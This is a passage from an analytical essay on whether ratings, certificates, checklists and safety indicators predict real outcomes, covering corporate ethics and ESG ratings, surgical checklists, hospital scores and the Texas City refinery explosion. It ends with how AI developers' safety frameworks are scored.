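The legal scholar Susan Sturm studied Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot, which were trying out ways to reduce discrimination and to keep and promote people from underrepresented groups. She concluded that solutions have to come from inside each workplace, because a rule imposed from outside will not fit its daily routines well enough to change them. On this view, courts should leave employers room to experiment. Krawiec doubts that the three companies are typical, though she does not dispute what happened there. She also notes that Sturm recognised the danger of courts approving ineffective procedures without scrutiny.

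Krawiec has the better argument about what an outsider can infer. Three cases can show that programmes sometimes become part of how a company works, but a rater needs to know how often this happens and how to recognise it. The reply is more useful to people inside a company, because it gives them a reason not to dismiss a hotline or code just because executives introduced it for show.

Symbolic and serious programmes should differ most when following the rules costs money. Ethical Systems suggests that senior managers ask how their organisation has treated people who bring in a lot of business but behave unethically, whether it would give up profitable work that was lawful but unethical, and whether compliance officers join business decisions early. These are better questions for outsiders too. Answering them requires evidence of particular decisions, which former employees or court records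 may provide when the company's own documents do not. Jüttner observes in *Corporate Compliance and Business Ethics between Claim and Reality* that serious scandals have continued even at companies whose programmes had passed audits and won awards.

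## Certificates and company ratings built from documents

The company ratings that investors buy condense many documents into a single verdict, as a passed audit or an award does. A rater chooses a list of items, such as whether a company has a recycling programme or enough independent directors, then scores each item, weights the scores and adds them up. A certificate reduces the result further, to a pass or a fail.

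An investor can compare 500 companies this way in an afternoon, but a single total can hide large differences between them. If a rater subtracts bad marks from good ones, a company with five good marks for its environmental programmes and five bad ones for its pollution scores zero, the same as a company with no marks of either kind.

### How to test a score

To test a rating, a researcher records each company's score on a certain date. Later she collects outcomes from a source the rater doesn't control, such as government pollution data, and checks whether companies with better scores did better than others of similar size in the same industry. The scores have to come before the outcomes because a rater can choose weights that fit what has already happened.

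A score can pass this test without adding new information. Companies that polluted heavily last year usually pollute heavily this year, so a rater could forecast pollution fairly well by copying last year's figures. The researcher can therefore also hold past outcomes constant, in effect comparing two companies with the same past emissions but different scores to see whether the one with the better score now emits less.

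The second test, which holds a company's past emissions constant, can be too strict. Good management may already have lowered those emissions, in which case the test removes part of the benefit it is meant to measure. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) discuss this problem in *Rating the Ratings*, where they tested whether ratings forecast profits, with and without such a control. It makes sense to report both results, since the first test shows whether a score predicts the outcome and the second shows whether it adds anything to the company's past record.

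### Environmental strengths and concerns

KLD, an American rating firm, gave companies a yes or no on 14 environmental items. Seven were "strengths", mostly programmes, products and equipment, such as pollution prevention and recycling. The other seven were "concerns", several of which described harm already on record, such as fines and heavy emissions. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared these ratings for 588 large US companies between 1991 and 2003 with official data on pollution and violations that became available about two years later.

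The concerns predicted these outcomes. The table shows the difference associated with one additional concern.

| Outcome | One more concern | One more concern, with the past outcome held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

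The total number of strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with any of these outcomes. KLD awarded one of the strengths for notably strong pollution prevention programmes. Companies with that strength later had slightly lower emissions and penalties, but the differences could have been due to chance. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, perhaps because heavy polluters have more reason to set up environmental programmes.

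The concerns were useful mainly to people who had not seen the underlying data. A company's past emissions, together with its size, its industry and the year, accounted for 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 ratings raised this to 83.2%, while replacing past emissions with the ratings lowered it to about 74.5%. KLD could have used the same emissions data, and an investor concerned about pollution would have done better to look at the data directly.

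Scoring each item yes or no lost some information, because a company just over the threshold got the same score as one that emitted ten times as much. KLD also recorded a concern for substantial emissions at only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales, though it flagged 81% of the largest polluters in absolute terms.

Chatterji and his co-authors recommend giving much more weight to past outcomes. They link their result to research in fields from college admissions to medical diagnosis, where simple rules based on objective information are usually more accurate than experts who add their own judgement. A rater's opinion of a company's management may be partly right but can still contain enough error to make the forecast worse.

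The study covered only pollution and violations, so it doesn't show whether the strengths predict successes such as new green products. KLD's ratings did better on diversity and corporate governance. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that they predicted later performance on both, and that past performance did not fully explain this. Diversity may be easier to rate because an outsider can count the women on a board but has to judge the quality of a pollution programme.

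### Four ratings of corporate governance

Governance ratings assess how well a company's board and rules keep its managers in check. They became popular after Enron collapsed, and the firms that sold them made bold claims. The largest of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), said its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom.

Daines and his co-authors took four ratings from the end of 2005 and checked whether the companies later corrected accounts they had already published (restatements) or faced class-action lawsuits. They ran each test with and without adjustments for factors such as a company's size and either its debts or its share-price history.

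| Rating | How the rating firm produced it | Better rating, fewer restatements? | Better rating, fewer lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGQ, from ISS | About 64 weighted variables, largely from filings and company surveys | No | No |
| GMI | Hundreds of narrow questions about practices and compliance with rules | Yes | Only with adjustments |
| TCL | Analysts' judgement, expressed as a grade from A to F | No | Only without adjustments |
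| AGR, from Audit Integrity | Statistical analysis, mainly of accounting data | Yes | Yes |

Even the successful ratings were of limited use for identifying which companies would restate their accounts. Of 1,489 companies, 108 did. A statistical model without a governance rating flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With GMI's rating added, the model flagged 240 companies, and 28 of them restated. The model found more of the companies that restated, but the share of flagged companies that did so hardly changed, from 11% to 12%. An investor very anxious to avoid restatements might accept so many false alarms, but most investors would not.

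ISS's rating probably did poorly in part because of how ISS chose the weights. The firm said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests of how governance variables were related to risk and performance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 200 of these would look significant even if none of the variables mattered. Weights chosen this way can fit past data well but fail to predict future results. Daines and colleagues raise this possibility, although they had no direct evidence of it. ISS also advised shareholders how to vote, and its advice was only weakly related to its rating. A rating 28.5 points higher on a 100-point scale was associated with an increase of only about six percentage points in the chance that ISS would support a proposal.

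The correlations between the ratings were also close to zero, except for GMI's and ISS's, which had a correlation of 0.48. AGR's focus on accounting explains some of this, but TCL, ISS and GMI all claimed to assess how well companies were governed. Since TCL's grades were unrelated to the other two ratings, the three cannot all have measured governance well.

Of the four ratings, AGR relied most on companies' actual figures and best predicted profits and share returns. This fits the findings on KLD's concerns. But GMI's rating, which came mostly from yes-or-no questions, predicted restatements at least as well, so a checklist of practices can be informative. GMI also asked whether companies complied with securities regulations, which is partly a question about their record.

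*Rating the Ratings* concludes, in the abstract of its published version, that commercial ratings did not predict such outcomes precisely or strongly enough to justify most of the rating firms' claims. Yet in a survey that Daines and colleagues cite, directors called a low governance rating a red flag that made them monitor managers more closely.

### Anti-corruption disclosures that did predict

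Transparency International, an organisation that campaigns against corruption, rated what large companies said about their own efforts to prevent bribery in 2007. The rating predicted later allegations of corruption, even though a rating based on companies' own statements ought to be easy to fake.

A company could earn up to 50 points. Ten were for strategy, such as joining an anti-corruption initiative, and 15 were for policies on matters such as gifts and political contributions. The other 25 were for management systems, including training, protection for whistleblowers, monitoring and action against employees who broke the rules. Transparency International gave management systems half the points because it thought companies could more easily use strategies and policies as public relations.

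*Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (Healy and Serafeim, 2012) studied 480 of the companies. Companies in industries prone to corruption and companies that had recently faced enforcement action tended to score higher, so a raw comparison of high and low scores might have misleadingly linked good disclosure to bribery.

They therefore estimated each company's expected score from its home country, industry, recent enforcement history, auditor, board and other characteristics, and subtracted that from its actual score. In an invented example, an oil company that scored 30 when similar companies typically scored 22 would be 8 points above expectation, and a retailer that scored 20 when similar companies scored 24 would be 4 points below. Companies that scored above expectation had fewer media articles alleging corruption over the next three years, even with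 past allegations held constant.

High scorers also seem to have given up some sales growth in regions with a lot of corruption. Low scorers' sales grew faster there over three years, by an amount Healy and Serafeim put at between 12.3% and 15.9%, while in cleaner regions there was no significant difference. If the high scorers' policies had been only for show, it would be hard to explain why they grew more slowly where bribes were most useful. But high scorers kept their profitability as they grew in the corrupt regions, whereas low scorers became less profitable, so the net effect on company value was close to zero.

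A company that sells expensive, specialised products might grow more slowly in poor countries, where corruption is often worse, even if it never refuses to pay a bribe. Healy and Serafeim tested this explanation on 72 companies that sold basic commodities, which differ little between producers, and got similar results.

The study could only partly separate the effect of the policies from existing differences between the companies that adopted them, because it had ratings for a single year and no outside event had forced some companies to change their policies. The policies may therefore predict conduct without causing it. The study also measured corruption by media allegations, and journalists presumably miss most bribes.

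*An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (Serafeim, 2016), the published version, repeats the main finding that companies with lower-than-expected scores later had more corruption news. According to the American Accounting Association, the ratings of individual companies were confidential. A company would therefore have gained little by writing its reports to please that rater, which may help explain why the score was informative.

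### Certificates and voluntary programmes

The chemical industry's American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the deadly 1984 leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the industry's reputation. Members committed to improving their environmental and safety performance, but before 2002 no third party certified that they did so, and they faced no penalties for poor performance.

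King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether a voluntary industry programme could work through the pressure companies feel to behave like their peers. They found little support for this idea, and concluded that opportunism can overcome such pressure and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies and that the analysis adjusted for plant size and products. Those adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they don't rule out a selection effect, since companies chose whether to join.

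*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three reasons membership could be a poor signal. Companies with bad records may join because they have the most to gain from a respectable logo. After joining, a member can relax because nobody checks its conduct. And since the public judges the chemical industry as a whole, a company can benefit from its competitors' efforts while doing little itself.

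ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, produced a more favourable result. It requires a company to have a system for managing its environmental impact but does not set emissions limits. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations.

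Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek a certificate. To account for this, Prakash and Potoski used a treatment-effects analysis in a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. They modelled which facilities join as well as how they perform, to try to remove the part of the difference that comes from who joined. This is better than comparing members with non-members directly, but it can still mislead if something the researchers didn't measure, such as a conscientious plant manager, influenced both joining and performance.

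The evidence on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, shows why it helps to separate whether safer workplaces get certified from whether certification makes workplaces safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) point out in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that such standards require only certain processes and procedures, so a certificate doesn't by itself show that a workplace is safe. They examined whether certified workplaces were safer.

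Bureau Veritas reports in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* that the study used US injury data and found that certification attracted organisations that were already safer. BSI reports that injuries and illnesses then fell by 20% at workplaces that adopted the standard, compared with similar workplaces without a certificate, and that injuries fell at every level of severity. Both firms sell certification and have an interest in good news about it, but the first finding does little to promote their product.

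Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified workplaces have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, while those about to seek a certificate have 4. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, certified workplaces will have 3.2. A company that chooses a certified supplier over an uncertified one can benefit from the whole gap between 5 and 3.2. A regulator who made certification compulsory could expect at most the 20% reduction, and probably less if reluctant companies did only the paperwork.

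Even similar workplaces can differ in ways that affect injuries, because a new director who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and replace dangerous machines. Employers also record their workers' injuries themselves and could leave some out, although severe ones are harder to hide.

### What the informative scores had in common

Certified standards did better than Responsible Care did in its early years, which suggests that outside checks matter. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes effective programmes as disciplining their members, through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and evaluating compliance impartially, often through a third party. An outside audit is less useful if the auditor fears losing a client by giving it a failing result.

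Outside raters also produced KLD's strengths and ISS's rating, and neither predicted the outcomes that researchers tested very well. An outside rater adds little if it mostly collects what companies say about themselves. But Transparency International also relied on self-reports, and its rating predicted allegations of corruption, so verification can't be the whole explanation.

How hard a programme's features are to fake may explain more. Krawiec points out that companies can easily copy the visible features of a good programme. Publishing a policy against bribery is easy in this way, but turning down contracts that require a bribe is not. Transparency International gave half its points for systems, which are harder to fake than policies, although a company could exaggerate those too.

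Once companies know how a rater awards points, they can improve the items that count most and neglect the rest. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* isolated the part of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that was related to the weights the rater gave to different criteria. That part did not predict fewer damaging incidents, either in the same month or over the next year, as it should have if companies had really improved on the heavily weighted criteria. The result held even when the analysis gave severe incidents more weight. Published scorecards of AI developers could create the same incentive.

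These studies are not a controlled comparison of rating methods, because the scores differed in many ways at once and the outcomes ranged from toxic emissions to newspaper articles. But the evidence is strongest for including past outcomes in a rating, because Chatterji's team compared them directly with ratings of the same companies. They are also harder to fake than a policy, at least where a regulator collects the data.

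A record of past outcomes is much less useful for rare events than for yearly pollution, because a company that is careless about an unlikely disaster may have a spotless record until it happens. In 98% of the yearly company records that Chatterji and colleagues studied, regulators had neither refused the company a hazardous-waste permit nor ordered one of its offshore facilities to shut down for safety reasons. None of KLD's overall scores, including the total of concerns, predicted which companies would later face either action.

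## Checklists and safety indicators in hospitals and hazardous industries

A refinery may go fifty years without an explosion, so its managers have to look for earlier signs of danger, such as small leaks or overdue repairs. Surgeons have a milder version of the same problem, because most operations go well whether or not the team is careful. But hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to check whether an indicator is associated with fewer deaths.

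### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, team members introduce themselves by name and check that they have the right patient, that antibiotics have been given on time and that no sponge is missing.

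Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

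They also recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. The checklist appears to have led to better care, and better care to fewer deaths, though the results for individual hospitals fit this explanation less well.

At one hospital in a high-income country, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after introducing the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At a hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, even though no patient received all six steps in either period because teams almost never recorded a check of the patient's airway. The share of patients there who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The increase in timely antibiotics was probably the most important change at that hospital,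 but the combined measure of all six steps did not reflect it.

The improvement at the first hospital is harder to explain. The checklist also required introductions and briefings, which may have helped, but the researchers could not measure them. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

### The same checklist across Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, which in effect made the checklist compulsory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted its checklist.

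| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Evidence of use | Data on six safety steps for each patient | Hospitals' own reports of 92%, later at least 98% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer in three months. The study was large enough, however, to rule out the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues had found.

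### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist more often than they did. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed it, and the hospital published the total. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted the figures in an editorial. His doubts are reasonable, because at one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations.

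Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell steeply among patients whose teams completed the checklist, but not among those whose teams completed part of it or none. Completing the checklist may have saved lives, but completion could predict survival very well even if it had no effect on it. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

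Nobody observed how Ontario's teams used the checklist, so we can't tell from the study whether they used it badly or whether it had little effect even when used properly. Either way, a patient could not have used the reported compliance rates to choose a safer hospital, because almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% in early 2013.

Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a control group, so other changes could have affected the results. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part, their administrators had to support the project, and a local investigator led it at each one. The investigators learned where their hospital's care had been deficient, and staff received training, so the study tested the checklist together with this support. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made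 no difference to the results, but staff could have known that someone was counting complications even when no observer was present.

The Ontario study included nearly all the province's surgical hospitals, so hospitals enthusiastic about checklists could not dominate the results. It relied on administrative records for complications, which are less accurate than data gathered by trained collectors, but deaths are unlikely to go unrecorded. The recorded rate of blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07% after the checklist was introduced. A checklist seems unlikely to cause clots, so the rise may reflect better detection, or chance, since the study tested many outcomes.

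Chance also helps explain why individual hospitals can sincerely report success. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, about five would show a significant change even if the checklist had no effect. If only the six hospitals that improved published their results, readers would conclude that the checklist works.

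People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada criticised Urbach's methods in an article published by Longwoods and worried that the study would harm patients. They had an interest in the checklist's success, but they also knew how hospitals had introduced it.

Ontario's lower risk of death can't be the main reason that deaths fell proportionally so much less there than in the eight hospitals. Most of Ontario's operations were day surgery, which few patients die from. But among patients who stayed in hospital, whose initial risk was about as high as in the eight hospitals, deaths still fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

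How much room there was to improve care may matter more. In the eight-hospital study, all four hospitals in high-income countries already gave antibiotics routinely in the operating room, but only one of the four in poorer countries did. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, where the drop could be due to chance. The results on deaths in richer countries therefore look closer to Ontario's. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference, because complications in the richer countries still fell from 10.3% to 7.1%.

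Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large effects either combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the patient's whole stay. Ontario did not require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals had some educational programme or special effort. Most plausibly, a checklist can help a team that learns to use it, especially where basic care is poor, but ordering hospitals to report its use achieves much less.

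### Hospital scores and deaths

American hospitals report a wider set of process measures, which the government publishes on its Hospital Compare website. The early measures covered three conditions, including heart attacks, for which they included whether patients received aspirin on arrival and a prescription for it on discharge. Clinical studies support these treatments, so there is better evidence for these measures than for most items on a corporate ethics checklist.

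Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, compared the 2004 performance scores of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. For each condition, they compared a hospital at the 75th percentile of scores with one at the 25th.

| Condition | Difference in death rates, in percentage points |
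|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.5 in hospital, 0.6 at 30 days, 1.2 at one year |
| Heart failure | From 0.1 in hospital to 0.2 at one year |
| Pneumonia | From 0.1 at 30 days to 0.5 in hospital |

A difference of 1.2 percentage points means 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 heart-attack patients, which is a worthwhile improvement. But Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, found that the heart-attack measures together accounted for only 6.0% of the variation in 30-day death rates among 962 hospitals. A patient who chose between hospitals by score would slightly improve her chances of survival, but could still easily pick the one with the higher death rate.

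Another study found a similar relationship, but its result looks more favourable because it is expressed in relative terms, and relative differences usually sound larger than absolute ones. According to the Commonwealth Fund (2007), an American health-research foundation, Jha and colleagues found that high scores were associated with 7 to 15% lower odds of death for each of the three conditions. If 10% of patients die at one hospital, 10% lower odds at another means that about 9.1% die there.

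The scores also predicted larger differences in deaths than the measured treatments could explain. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, used clinical studies to calculate how much difference aspirin and the other treatments should make. For most heart-attack measures, the actual gap in deaths after a year was three times as large. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin presumably do other things well too, such as diagnosing patients quickly.

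Taken at face value, the measured treatments account for about 4 of the 12 lives per 1,000, and other differences between the hospitals account for 8. As with certified workplaces, someone who chooses a high-scoring hospital could benefit from the whole gap, but a low-scoring hospital that improves only the treatments on the list can expect to save about 4 lives per 1,000. It might save more if its efforts to raise its score also improved other care, but the score doesn't show how broad those efforts were.

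KevinMD (2016), a medical blog, reports that hospitals followed the measured processes far more often once the results were public, but that a study by Andrew Ryan found no meaningful effect on patients' outcomes more than three years after Hospital Compare began. Some critics replied that hospitals would reduce deaths only if the government published death rates. These findings fit the idea that hospitals' scores were partly a sign of good care that the measures didn't cover, and that hospitals could raise their scores without improving that care.

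### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

Hospitals can compare their scores with deaths every month. The oil company BP had no similar way to check the risk of a major explosion at its Texas City refinery, and its managers relied on a measure of something other than that risk.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a refinery unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep sixteen minutes before the explosion, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people working in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180 others.

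BP had been paying close attention to safety, but mostly to the wrong kind. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reviewed the company's five American refineries. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can lead to fires and explosions. (Here "process" means the industrial process, so a process-safety figure need not be a process indicator.)

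A company can reduce injuries by fixing handrails and reminding people to wear seat belts. These measures don't make a tower's alarm more reliable, so the injury rate can fall while the risk of an explosion grows. BP took its falling injury rates to mean that process safety was acceptable too.

The Chemical Safety Board found many signs at Texas City that pointed the other way.

| Sign | What it showed before the explosion |
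|---|---|
| Personal injury rate | Very low |
| Escapes of hazardous material | Up from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004 |
| Process-safety tasks completed | 95% in 2002 and 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% |
| Liquid level in the tower | Above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of start-ups in five years |
| Survey and interviews with staff | Exceptional fear of a catastrophe |

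Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that its safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP executives had considered intervening further but decided not to because injury rates had improved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so focused less on rarer disasters.

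The warnings look unmistakable now partly because we know an explosion followed. The panel found that all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks, but only one of them had this explosion. These weaknesses were an excellent reason to repair all five refineries, but they would have been much less useful for predicting which one would explode, or when.

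### What a leading indicator would have to measure

A leading indicator changes before the outcome does, early enough for someone to act. For a rare disaster, it has to measure whether the safeguards against that particular disaster work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refinery tower overfills ten times a year. An alarm normally lets operators stop in time, but it fails in one overfill out of 50, and when it fails, the escaping vapour ignites one time in 50. The refinery would have an explosion about once every 250 years. If neglected maintenance raised the alarm's failure rate to one in five, the refinery would have one about every 25 years.

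A refinery would have about a 96% chance of going ten years without an explosion with the good alarm and a 67% chance with the bad one, so such a record would hardly reveal the change. Baker's panel was right that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well". Fifty tests of the alarm would be far more informative, because about one would fail at the well-maintained refinery and about ten at the neglected one.

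Halving the number of overfills would also halve the refinery's risk, even with no change to the alarm. A useful set of indicators would therefore count how often the plant enters a dangerous state, how often each safeguard fails when tested, and how long known faults go unrepaired. The example assumes that safeguards fail independently, but neglected maintenance can disable several at once, which makes a disaster more likely than the product of their separate failure rates.

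Companies often count near misses, but these counts are as ambiguous as counts of hotline calls. Of eight earlier incidents with the same vent system at Texas City, three were missing from every BP database, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. Records of the tower's liquid level were a better source because the computer made them automatically, but managers didn't review them.

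An indicator can also become unreliable once pay depends on it. Texas City's process-safety manager said the share of tasks completed had fallen since the company dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have encouraged people to do necessary repairs, but it also gave them a reason to mark unfinished tasks as finished. Consultants who surveyed the site warned of a "check the box" mentality. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the repairs to find out whether the higher completion rate under the bonus reflected work actually done.

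Good engineering reasons to expect a safety indicator to work do not prove that it does. No single refinery has enough explosions to test an indicator, so researchers would have to pool data from many plants and measure more frequent events, such as large leaks and fires. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the Board counts the development and tracking of safety indicators among the advances since 2005. This is evidence that companies use the indicators, but it gives little information about how well they predict disasters.

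### Requiring firms to plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer defend requiring each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. They argue that this makes most sense where outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ too much for a uniform technical rule. Refineries are an example. A regulator could not sensibly require the same alarm at every refinery, because the right alarm depends on the plant. Setting a limit on explosions and leaving the method to the company would also be of little use, because even a dangerous plant will probably go a decade without one.

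The argument has some merit, since a firm usually knows its own equipment better than a regulator does. But when outcomes are hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the plans work. A firm can write a plan and not follow it, just as it can with a code of conduct, and the regulator may not find out for decades. The case for requiring plans is therefore much stronger if someone can check what firms do with them.

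Lori Bennear's 2007 study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested planning laws in an area where outcomes are easier to measure. It examined American state laws that require industrial plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but generally don't require them to carry out the plans. Plants covered by these laws reduced their reported releases more than plants elsewhere did, although the benefit seemed to fade after several years. This is good evidence that planning can change what firms do. A manager who has to trace where a chemical goes may discover that the plant is wasting some of it.

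States that passed such laws may have differed from other states in ways that also reduced pollution, and plants estimate their own releases. Bennear's result is also less reassuring about plans to prevent rare disasters such as explosions. A plant can see each year whether its plan has reduced toxic releases, and often saves money if it has, whereas a refinery saves money by skipping a safety repair and may never see the consequences.

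Inspections check conduct as well as documents, and the evidence that they reduce injuries is unusually strong. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used the fact that California's workplace-safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. Inspected workplaces went on to have fewer injuries than similar eligible workplaces that the regulator did not choose, with no detectable loss of jobs. Careful employers could not volunteer for these inspections, so the study largely avoids the selection effect that complicates research on voluntary standards such as OHSAS 18001.

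The inspection study and Bennear's measured different outcomes in different industries, so they can't show whether a government should spend more on planning rules or on inspectors. The inspection study also covers ordinary workplace injuries, which can fall while the risk of an explosion rises, as Texas City showed. OSHA had rules on process safety and inspected the refinery several times before 2005, mostly after deaths, but it did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe. Few of its inspectors had the specialised training for a full process-safety inspection. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations there that it classed as egregious and wilful.

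## How AI developers' safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies are scored

An AI developer's safety framework resembles the plans that some laws require of industrial plants. Outsiders can hardly check whether a framework works, so raters rely heavily on documents. As far as anyone knows, the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with an AI model's help, have not happened. Companies also keep much of the evidence of how careful they are private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, can't cover how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

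### What a framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve have done so and six have not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. They used a four-part standard drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

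One example is the risk that a model helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under risk identification, the company would explain how this could happen and how it looks for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Under risk analysis, it would state how much risk it accepts and set two thresholds, one for the model's danger, such as a score on a test of laboratory skills, and one for its safeguards, such as how often people can trick the model into answering a forbidden question (a jailbreak). Once the model crosses the first threshold, the safeguards have to meet the second, and if they can't, the company pauses. Under risk treatment, the company would describe the safeguards, including security against theft, filters against misuse, and evidence that the model won't act against its developer's wishes. Under risk governance, it would name who decides on a release, who can object and who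 audits the process.

Actual frameworks are much vaguer. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. For AI that improves itself, it does set a measurable threshold of progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. None commits to a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak rate below 1%.

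### How SaferAI scores them

Stelling and her co-authors turned their standard into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One researcher scored the criteria in the first three parts, another scored the fourth part, governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. A framework can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be, averaged the scores in each part, and gave the four parts equal weight in the overall score.

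Scores depend heavily on wording. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it, since outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do. Google DeepMind lost marks for writing that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary".

The researchers scored only the frameworks, not anything else the companies had published. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model in any way they like to find unexpected weaknesses. If this isn't in the current framework, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or only tried it once. The rule is sensible for scoring commitments, but it means a company gets no credit for good practice it hasn't promised to continue.

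The table shows seven of the twelve companies. The last row combines the best mark that any company got on each criterion.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
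| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

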